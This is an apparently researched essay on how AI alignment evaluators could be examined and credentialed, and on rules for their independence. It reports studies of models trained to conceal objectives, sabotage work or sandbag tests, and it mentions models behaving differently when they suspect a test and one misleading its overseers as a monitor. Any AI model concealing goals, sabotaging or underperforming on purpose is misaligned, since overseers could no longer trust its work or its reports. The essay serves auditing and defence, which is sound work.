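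This is a good argument against certifying that somebody can tell whether a model is aligned. It is weaker against a minimum standard of method, because an examiner can see whether a candidate has followed a sound method without knowing the model's true aims. The 2026 investigations already suggest some requirements:

- Publish the scenarios and number of runs behind every rate, or show them to a reviewer if publishing them would spoil the test.
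- Measure how often the model suspects a test, both in its own reasoning and when asked.
- Vary the likely causes separately before naming one.
- Test a model's statements about its beliefs against its behaviour.
- State what access the evaluator had and which conclusions it rules out.

None of these depends on who is right about the newer models. Anthropic's July explanation would have failed the fourth, and a reviewer applying it could have objected in July instead of September. AISI and Anthropic used different tests but agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared, so the methods can produce reliable findings.

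An evaluator could meet all five requirements and still miss the problem because nobody had thought of the right exercise. Anthropic's testers might have missed it for this reason before releasing Mythos 5, however carefully they had worked. Experience of past failures would help, so candidates should have to study incidents like these and propose scenarios that would have exposed them earlier. Proposing a scenario for a failure that hasn't happened yet would be a harder test, and examiners have no reliable way to mark it.

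## How evaluators could be examined

An examiner can hide a failure and see whether candidates find it, but can't mark a prediction about a failure that nobody has seen. Security examiners, for example, hide trophy files for candidates to find. The nearest equivalent in AI is a planted-behaviour model, which is trained to have a hidden trait, so the examiner knows the right answer. An exam built on such models would face some problems that are familiar in other professions, and three ISO standards deal with them.

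### Three standards for testing the testers

ISO/IEC 17024 is a standard for bodies that certify people, such as welders and gas fitters. INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a guide from Ireland's accreditation body, explains that a scheme starts with a job analysis. The scheme's designers list the tasks, the competence each task needs, any prerequisites, how to examine candidates and how often to recertify them. A job analysis for AI evaluators is possible now, because people in the field broadly know what the work involves.

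The exam must also be valid and reliable. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of the standard's latest edition, defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability means that scores are consistent across times, places, versions of the exam and examiners. An exam body could check reliability by having two examiners mark the same reports. Validity is harder to show, because the best evidence would be that people who pass go on to find more faults in real models, and nobody knows how many faults a real model has.

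ISO/IEC 17025 is a standard for testing laboratories. Its requirements include staff competence, validated methods, measurement uncertainty and traceability, according to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* from IAS, an American accreditation body. A measurement is traceable when a chain of comparisons links it to an agreed reference, such as the national standard of mass for a shop's scales. A laboratory that tests AI can already keep good records and put a confidence interval around a model's cheating rate. The interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the chosen scenarios were unrepresentative. There is also no national standard for deception against which to check the result.

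A water laboratory can validate a method by adding a known amount of lead to clean water and measuring how much the method finds. An evaluator can similarly test a method on a model with a known behaviour planted in it. An important weakness of the analogy is that a planted trait may differ from one that arose by accident, whereas the added lead is the same substance as lead from an old pipe.

ISO/IEC 17043 covers proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine the same item and an organiser scores each laboratory against a known answer or against the others. In the final draft of the current edition, ISO (2023) allows the item to be a data set, so a model file should qualify. Model files even have an advantage over physical samples, because their copies are identical. The organiser of a water test, for example, must show that every bottle has the same contents and that they won't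 change in the post.

Other requirements are harder to meet. The organiser must prevent collusion, keep the answers from leaking early and work out how many participants the statistics need. There may be too few frontier evaluators to calculate a useful average, although an organiser who planted the trait doesn't need one. Participants are also supposed to treat the item like a routine sample. A laboratory that knows it is being tested may assign its best staff, much as a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well.

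Government institutes have begun to compare their methods. After its first joint test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes listed the effect of small methodological differences as its first lesson. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later agreed on the main features of an agent before testing whether agents leaked data during 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. Comparisons like these can show that two institutes disagree, but the organiser needs a test item with a known answer to show which one is wrong.

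### Four kinds of evidence

A credential could be based on a written exam, a practical exam, a portfolio of past work, or a blind proficiency test, in which the evaluator doesn't know that a particular job is a test.

| Evidence | What it probably predicts | Main cost | How people could game it | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Whether someone knows the statistics and common errors | Writing new questions | Memorising leaked questions | Questions about particular tools |
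| Practical exam | Whether someone can search a model and interpret what it does | Training and checking the models | Sharing answers, or learning tricks that work only on planted traits | The models and the ways of hiding traits |
| Portfolio | The quality of work under real constraints | Experienced reviewers' time | Submitting only the best reports, or a colleague's work | Reports on much weaker models |
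| Blind proficiency test | How a laboratory handles an ordinary job | A full evaluation and a developer's help | Recognising the test | The planted model |

A written exam can test more than memory. For example, candidates could explain what a set of test runs that found no problems shows when many of the runs repeat the same scenario. But someone could answer perfectly and still not know how to elicit the behavior they are testing for from a model.

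A portfolio is better evidence of that. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that evaluators' LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing, but have they ever really done any of this?" A few complete reports, with an interview about the decisions behind them, would do much to answer that question. However, developers may keep the reports confidential, and a talented newcomer has none to submit. Like the reports the NCSC samples, a portfolio also doesn't show which faults the evaluator missed.

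A blind test would be the most convincing evidence. When a laboratory applied for accreditation, it could agree that one of its jobs over the next two years might be a test. A developer would then give it a model with a planted behaviour, presented as an ordinary pre-release version. Each test would occupy a skilled team for weeks, so an accreditor could run one only occasionally. The developer would also have to keep the test secret, and the model would have to be good enough to pass for a real release.

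A written exam followed by a practical one is probably the best compromise for individuals, since the written exam can cheaply screen out people who don't know the basics. Blind tests make more sense for laboratories.

### Experiments with planted traits

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from the automatic scorer used in training, whether or not that served the user. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

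The experiment showed that people can find a hidden objective, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate precisely how often they will. Even if the teams were equally good, a 95% confidence interval for their chance of success would run from about 19% to 99%. The experiment also included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have mistakenly reported a hidden objective in one.

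Two later experiments did include harmless models, with very different results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic prepared three models trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher, who then had two hours to classify the models, got all five right. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that only 3% of the time, but someone who classifies 75% of models correctly would do it 24% of the time. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

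In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem for a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI. Some of the five models had been trained to underperform on certain tests (sandbagging), and others had harmless oddities meant to mislead the investigators. The team of three or four people had 160 person-hours in the first round and 80 in the second, when they could also train the models. In the first round they classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagging model and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. In the second they classified two correctly.

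The exam may have been impossible with current methods, so the result doesn't show that these people were bad at their jobs. An examining body should therefore try out its models on experienced evaluators first and drop any that none of them can solve. It could keep Taylor and colleagues' rule for a win, which required understandable evidence for every accusation as well as the right answers.

*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 traits. Some models flatter everyone, while another gives nothing but positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and fairly small model. It found the trait in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The investigator had ten guesses for each model,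 which is too generous for an exam because a real report with ten contradictory findings would be little use.

The investigator often had the evidence but misread it. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it concluded that the model was flattering the user. An examiner would have to decide in advance whether such an answer deserves partial credit.

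### Twenty models and a pass mark of 16

Suppose an exam has 20 planted-behaviour models and candidates must find the trait in at least 16. If a candidate finds each trait with probability $d$, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}d^k(1-d)^{20-k}$$

A candidate with a true detection rate of 90% passes about 96% of the time. At a detection rate of 75%, the chance of passing is 41%, and at 60% it is 5%. The exam therefore separates strong candidates from weak ones well, but the result for those in between is close to chance. Raising the pass mark to 17 would reduce the 75% candidate's chance of passing to 23%, but 13% of candidates with a 90% detection rate would then fail.

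A smaller exam with the same 80% pass mark would be cheaper but much less informative.

| Planted models | Pass mark | Finds 90% of traits | Finds 75% | Finds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% pass | 63% pass | 34% pass |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 53% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 41% | 5% |
| 40 | 32 | 98% | 30% | 0.6% |

With five models, a third of the weak candidates would pass. Retakes have a similar effect. Someone who finds 75% of traits has an 80% chance of passing the 20-model exam at least once in three attempts, so a body that allows unlimited retakes will eventually certify almost everyone at that level. Each retake also needs new models, or the candidate will already know some of the answers.

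In the exam described so far, a candidate can safely assume that every model has something wrong with it. To measure false alarms, the examiner could add ten clean models, with no planted trait, and fail anyone who flags more than two of them. A candidate who flags 10% of clean models would pass this part 93% of the time, and one who flags 40% would pass 17% of the time. A candidate who finds 90% of planted traits and flags 10% of clean models would pass both parts about 89% of the time.

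Even a 10% false-alarm rate may be too high in practice. If only one real model in twenty had a serious hidden trait, a candidate with that rate would be wrong in about two thirds of their accusations. The exam should therefore also require candidates to say how confident they are and what further test would confirm or rule out the trait.

If the clean models are completely unmodified, a candidate who can inspect their internals may recognise them because they show no signs of extra training, so it would be better to give them harmless extra training of a similar kind. They may also have faults of their own. In the saboteur experiment, one of the harmless models wrote a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor. A candidate who reports a real fault that the examiner didn't know about shouldn't lose marks for it, so candidates need a way to appeal with evidence.

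The time needed depends mostly on how well the traits are hidden. At 24 minutes a model, the pace of the saboteur experiment, examining all 30 models would take 12 hours, not counting the AI auditor's work. At 32 person-hours a model, the pace of the first sandbagging round, it would take one person about 24 weeks. A realistic exam would have to use traits that are easier to find, or give each candidate fewer models and accept more mistakes about who is competent.

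### Whether the skill carries over

An exam like this is useful only if people who are good at finding planted traits are also good at finding natural ones. There is some reason to expect this, because both tasks require thinking of varied situations, noticing odd behaviour and ruling out innocent explanations. But planted traits may also leave signs that natural ones don't.

Developers usually plant a trait by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the originals and found clues about the planted trait even when the models were processing unrelated text. A candidate who learned this method could do very well in an exam but find it useless on a real model, where training on many kinds of data would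 leave much fainter traces. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a trait.

The training method affects how easily tools can find a planted trait, even when the trait is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Tools for reading the models' internals still found the trait much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural trait would develop. They conclude that there is substantial doubt about using current planted-behaviour models to judge such tools.

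Planting a trait can also make it unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a model with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Its training taught it to answer only yes or no, so it gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. A candidate who failed to find the rule might have failed because the training had damaged the model. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a trait appears when it should and not otherwise, that the model can still hold a conversation and answer general questions, and that its ordinary writing and internal activity look natural. An exam body could reject any model that fails these checks.

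The *AuditBench* results show how much the choice of models could affect who passes. With its best tool, the AI investigator found 86.6% of traits in models that had learned them from written descriptions and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It averaged 22.2% across tools in models that had learned their traits from example conversations and received the stronger training. If each rate applied equally to every trait, the investigator would pass a 20-model exam about 88% of the time with the first kind of model and almost never with the second.

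If skill at finding one kind of planted trait doesn't guarantee success with another, it may not carry over to natural traits either. Using several training methods to plant the traits would reduce this problem. It would also make the calculation for 20 models more trustworthy, because if one trick worked on all of them, the exam would in effect have only one question.

Developers sometimes discover a fault in a model months after release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Before announcing such a fault, a developer could give the model to people who had taken the planted-trait exam and see whether those with high scores were more likely to find it. A few dozen cases would provide real evidence that the exam is valid. Collecting them would be slow, and a developer shouldn't delay a warning to users for the sake of an exam.

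Until someone does this, failing results may be more useful to employers than passing ones. A candidate who misses planted traits that most others find will probably miss subtler natural ones too, but a candidate who finds them may only have learned how examiners hide traits.

### The person, the team or the laboratory

Evaluators mostly work in teams, so one person's certificate may be weak evidence of an evaluation's quality. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) calls for guidance on how to build teams that combine technical skill with assurance training.

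Examining only teams would hide large differences between their members. Three people might each find 60% of planted traits and have a 5% chance of passing the 20-model exam alone. If their misses are independent and the team reports everything any of them finds, together they would find about 94% of the traits and have about a 99% chance of passing. One of them could then join another company and truthfully claim to have been on a team that passed.

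The team would also combine its members' false alarms. If each member wrongly flags 10% of clean models, the team will wrongly flag about 27%, and its chance of staying within two false alarms on ten clean models falls to 46%. A good team needs someone who can tell which of its findings are wrong, and an exam for individuals may not show who can do that.

An evaluation also depends on the laboratory, which provides the computing power, looks after the model files, keeps tests contained and decides whether a worried junior employee can delay a report. Even a brilliant evaluator can't do a three-week job properly if the laboratory allows only two days.

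It therefore makes sense to credential both people and laboratories. A person could earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 17024 for the common core of skills and a named specialism. A laboratory could seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, with regular proficiency tests of the teams it sends to clients. Team membership changes too often for a permanent team credential, so each report could instead list the people who did the work, their certificates and the laboratory's latest proficiency test results.

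### Keeping the exam up to date

According to INAB, certificates under ISO/IEC 17024 are valid for three years. A three-year term may suit the common core, but a yearly exam seems safer for the practical part.

The exam models will need replacing even more often. Sheshadri and colleagues published their 56 models along with the list of traits, so the models are excellent for practice but can't be used in a secret exam. An exam body could replace perhaps a third of its models at each sitting and keep the rest to check that the new exam is about as hard as the old one. It would also have to watch for candidates passing on answers, since an answer such as "number seven flatters people" is easy to remember.

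Examining evaluators is harder now that AI systems do much of the searching. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent had found seven of ten planted behaviours. An exam that banned such tools, as OffSec bans chatbots, would be less like the job.

If candidates may use AI, part of their score reflects the tool's ability. The examiner can measure that part by first running the best available auditing agent on the same models. If the agent finds 12 of the 20 traits alone and a candidate using it finds 17, the candidate has probably added something. If the agent finds 17 alone, a pass shows little more than the ability to run it, and the exam needs harder models. Replacing the models when this happens is better than replacing them on a fixed schedule.

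People may still need to check the AI's conclusions. In the saboteur experiment, the AI auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but for two of the three saboteurs it failed to flag it in its overall report. The researcher caught both by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Examiners could give candidates a large set of transcripts and a flawed summary, and ask them what the summary left out. This would be cheaper than training new models, and it would test a skill that evaluators will need more as AI does more of the work.

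Examiners will want to use AI too. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to check whether each guess matched the planted trait, and an exam body could mark thousands of answers this way. But the AI Security Institute reported that, in a joint exercise on AI agents, AI judges' verdicts frequently differed from those of human annotators. The latest edition of ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment* (2026), adds requirements for certification bodies that use AI. In the 2025 draft, these included human oversight and expert validation of the results. A candidate who fails on one model's marking should at least be able to ask a person to read the answer.

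AI auditors could also sit the exam. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their AI investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. No person could take an exam that often, so an examiner could measure an AI auditor's detection rate far more precisely than a human's. The result would apply only to that version of the auditor with those tools, so a company that updated the auditor would have to run the exam again. The examiner should include target models from several developers, because an auditor may overlook faults that it shares with a model from the same company.

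## Independence and who would issue the credential

An exam that uses models with planted behaviours rewards candidates for finding faults. Paid work may reward the opposite, because the company paying for an evaluation would usually prefer a clean report and may not rehire an evaluator who keeps finding faults. A person could therefore pass every exam and still write unreliable reports, so whoever issues the credential will have to check independence as well as skill.

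### How a skilled evaluator can still be unreliable

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated hospital network in four of 20 runs, and two of the break-ins used a flaw that real hospitals might not have. The evaluator could reasonably report a success rate of 20% or 10%. The evaluator must also decide whether another week of elicitation is worthwhile, and whether to call the result "limited" or "concerning". A skilled evaluator can defend almost any of these choices. If the evaluator hopes to join the model's developer next year, several small decisions may all favour that company, and an outside reviewer would struggle to find one that was clearly wrong.

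An evaluator needs four kinds of independence from the company:

- Financial independence means that the evaluator's income and investments don't depend on the company or on the findings.
- Managerial independence means that the company doesn't own the evaluator, sit on its board or direct its staff.
- Personal independence means that the people doing the work have no job, job offer, relative or close friend at the company.
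- Operational independence means that the company doesn't control what the evaluator needs for the test, such as access, time, computing power and permission to publish.

A nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies is financially independent of them, but it has little operational independence if a company can cut off its access to models at any time. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this dependence on access makes evaluators subordinate to the companies they are supposed to check.

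Evaluators' funding also raises concerns about their independence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and traced every evaluation cited in them to the organisation that did it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 were done by outsiders. The same outsiders worked for several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The rest of the funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study could count only disclosed funding, so there may be more ties than it found.

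### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations, and says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

Under AEF-1, the company must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The rules on most other ties are weaker. The evaluator must disclose other potential conflicts, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. According to the AI Evaluator Forum, METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

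The forum's letter of September 2026 deals with embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months. Much of it concerns what the company must do:

- Hire several evaluators, none of which a frontier company owns or governs or has other significant business with, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Keep non-disclosure agreements narrow, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and allow them to publish after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
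- Refrain from retaliation, including lawsuits, when the findings are unflattering.
- Give evaluators the access that highly privileged employees have, including private conversations with staff.

The demand for access makes the demand for protection more important, because an evaluator who works on site has more to lose than one who uses the public version of the model. The letter calls for funding that gives evaluators confidence they will stay in business after a harsh report, but it doesn't say who should provide the money. It also asks for conditions like these to become standardised and enforceable, which the forum can't achieve alone.

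Several signatories run or work for organisations that would do the embedding, including METR, Transluce and FAR.AI. Most of their conditions would make the work harder to corrupt, and the signatories' affiliations are no reason to reject them. But nobody outside the field has to approve the rules or check that an evaluator filled in the list correctly.

### What Bak-Coleman finds missing

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules leave evaluators much less independent than they claim to be. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised the forum's funding and its members' career histories. People involved in the forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. A second essay then examined AEF-1 for loopholes.

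The clearest one concerns jobs. One checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who will join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that METR recorded "No" in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. In another case, someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, and this did not appear on the checklist.

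METR can partly answer the first example. Bak-Coleman links to the assessment's own disclosures as evidence of the job talks, so METR told readers more than the question required. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job offer even though no specific question does. However, readers still can't tell how the job talks affected the conclusions. Taking the person who had those talks off the evaluation would have been a better remedy.

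Former employees are a harder case. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. If evaluators couldn't test a former employer's models for that long, the field would lose many of the people who know the most about frontier models, because a lot of them learned the work at AI companies. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a more practical rule for their guideline-writing panels. A panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluation team could let a former employee build the tests and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

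AEF-1 also permits a company's competitor to have financial control over the evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses any stake the competitor holds. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire's report could be too harsh on OpenAI, which should worry a customer comparing the two companies' models as much as leniency would.

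The objection about donors is broader. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between all of these organisations. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had the same ties to an environmental watchdog. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the public will judge the whole structure, whatever any individual's motives are.

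This is a good argument for publishing donors' holdings. It is a weaker reason to distrust particular findings, partly because it is unclear which way the money would bias them. An investor in Anthropic gains from a favorable report on Claude, but many of the charities involved give because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and they may be more impressed by alarming results. An evaluator that turned down these donors might also have to take more money from the AI companies.

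Evaluators' dependence on companies for future access is probably the hardest problem. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who worries that only a glowing report will get them invited back, and concludes that AEF-1 can't address this. In its letter, the forum calls for protection against retaliation, but a company can wait until the contract ends and hire someone else, without suing anyone or breaking the contract. Journalists would notice if OpenAI dropped METR straight after a critical report, but they would be much less likely to notice if it dropped a little-known firm.

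The critique of AEF-1 appeared only on 3 December 2026, so the forum has had little time to respond. It could quickly fix the question about jobs by having it cover recent employers and current negotiations. Improving the checklist wouldn't solve the problem of future access, which would take someone with power over the companies.

### The candidates

Governments in Europe, Asia and the United States have plans that could lead to a credential but differ a lot in what they would check.

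| Possible issuer | What it would check | Whom it would cover | Legal force | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Independence, through AEF-1 | Evaluators that choose to use it | None | In use |
| EU AI Office | Qualifications and independence, as scores | Organisations that developers hire to test the most capable models | Indirect, through a voluntary code that helps show compliance with the AI Act | Proposal |
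| AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Skill at technical testing | Firms that test AI systems for customers | Voluntary | Launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| A British professional scheme | Competence and ethics | Individuals who work in AI assurance | Voluntary | Plan published in 2025 |
| California, designation | Expertise, methods and conflicts of interest | AI auditors that apply | Optional | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
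| California, registration | Information from the auditor, and later its conduct | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit | Compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Registry due by the same date |

### The EU's definition and its exemption

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to defining a competent frontier evaluator. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent outsiders test models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the particular risk, and skill and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

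A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The Code also exempts a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

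This exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but the more demanding the definition of "qualified", the easier it is for a developer to conclude that nobody qualifies. A public list of approved evaluators would help, because a regulator could ask the developer why it had not hired any of them.

The AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, has started to develop a way of scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which could support such a list. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, know how to run evaluations and be free from managerial, financial or operational influence by the developer. The participants liked the proposal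 overall but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The office published its response in October and said that its views may change as the field develops.

Scores for skill and independence give a developer more information than a pass or fail. They could show that one evaluator is excellent at biology but gets a third of its income from a single AI company. If the scores were added together, however, an evaluator with highly skilled staff and a parent company that sells services to OpenAI might get the same total as a competent, fully independent one. The AI Office could avoid this by setting separate minimum scores for skill and independence, much as CREST does for the two halves of its Registered exam.

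According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the proposed criteria would apply to evaluators whom developers hire, but not to the AI Act's scientific panel or to experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. Those appointed experts may have an important advantage, because draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed would give the Commission a legal right to demand access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on and everything else that the developer's employees can reach. A developer would then be unable to punish a harsh report by refusing access next time.

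### Singapore's firms and Britain's professionals

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme focuses much more on ordinary business uses of AI. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit under the government's media and technology agency, would accredit firms that can test AI systems in fields such as healthcare, finance, hiring and public services. The programme builds on a trial in which testers examined 30 AI applications from 14 sectors for problems such as prompt injection.

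Like CREST's Security Testing of AI, the programme would be more useful to a hospital buying a chatbot than to a frontier developer. The announced plan emphasises applications. It does not prevent accredited firms from testing frontier models, but accreditation would not be evidence of skill at that harder work.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. The market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, although independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of it. To raise quality, the department considered certifying professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured starting with professionals because the other two options depend on agreed technical standards, and AI assurance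 has few of them.

The department planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a description of the skills people in AI assurance need. An examining body would need both before it could write an exam. But the government that published the roadmap left office in 2026. Most of the 524 companies also probably do work very different from frontier evaluation, so a general certificate in AI assurance would be little help to a frontier developer unless it named the holder's specialism.

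### American laws that require audits or auditors

On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted a safety law for frontier developers. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on similar bills in California and New York. The law requires developers to have an independent audit every year, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Chicago Tribune, 2026) objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist.

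California, by contrast, will approve auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, one of two bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measurements, employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", and manages conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations for reasons including misleading applications, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

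The agency has until the start of 2028 to define "sufficient". It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the work well, but their employers would benefit from a lenient definition.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered. Registration is in effect a licence, but the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no exam. Auditors must supply information about themselves, pay a fee and follow independence rules. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

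One of these rules bars auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while they are auditing it, which closes part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. An earlier draft would also have banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law doesn't include those bans, but it does include a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, which may cover some of the same cases. Unless that general ban applies, an auditor could start negotiating a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

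The definition of a covered audit matters even more. An earlier version of SB 813 covered assessments of whether an AI system or model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version covers only audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks that a company kept a record of its tests therefore probably needs to register, but this may not be required of an evaluator who runs those tests, for example to find out whether a model can hack a hospital.

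Licensed accountants and their firms are also exempt from some reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because a state board already regulates them. This avoids duplication, and accountants' independence rules are stricter than most evaluators'. But the exemption makes entry slightly easier for accountants, whose licence doesn't test skill with AI models.

An early version of SB 813 would also have given developers a legal defence if a certified model harmed someone, and a later version would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change was wise, because a certificate that protected a company from lawsuits would have given it a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed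 assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people.

Other states may go further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. A bill published by the New York State Senate would allow only verifiers accredited by a state office to check developers' annual reports. The office would have to review its rules every year to account for the supply of verifiers, gaps in past checks and new knowledge about catastrophic risk. Annual review makes sense because a model can make a test obsolete within months.

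Congress has not settled the matter. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to MLex (2026), the bill as introduced would require third-party audits of frontier developers and override new state rules on the same subject, but it had not advanced by September. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes another bill, the VET AI Act, under which the standards agency NIST would write specifications and guidelines for third-party evaluators. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI told California it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, but called the state's laws a step in the right direction.

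Illinois requires developers to have an auditor every year, and California will eventually have a list of auditors, so together the two states have the parts of a working scheme. An Illinois developer could choose from California's list, but until 2028 at the earliest it will have to judge auditors for itself, as the companies in the White House accord must do this month.

### An overseer for the auditors

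Auditors also need oversight after they qualify. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed oversight modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

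Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Before then, audit firms had mostly policed one another. An accounting firm must now register with the board before it can audit a public company, and must follow the board's standards. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They read the working papers from some of the firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Fees from public companies and brokers pay for most of the board's work, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects for funding.

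A version for AI could read the transcripts behind an evaluation, check whether the evaluator had given the model suitable tools, and compare different evaluators' reports on similar models to notice if one firm never found anything wrong. Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An overseer could approve a small firm for the first level without implying that it could handle the fourth.

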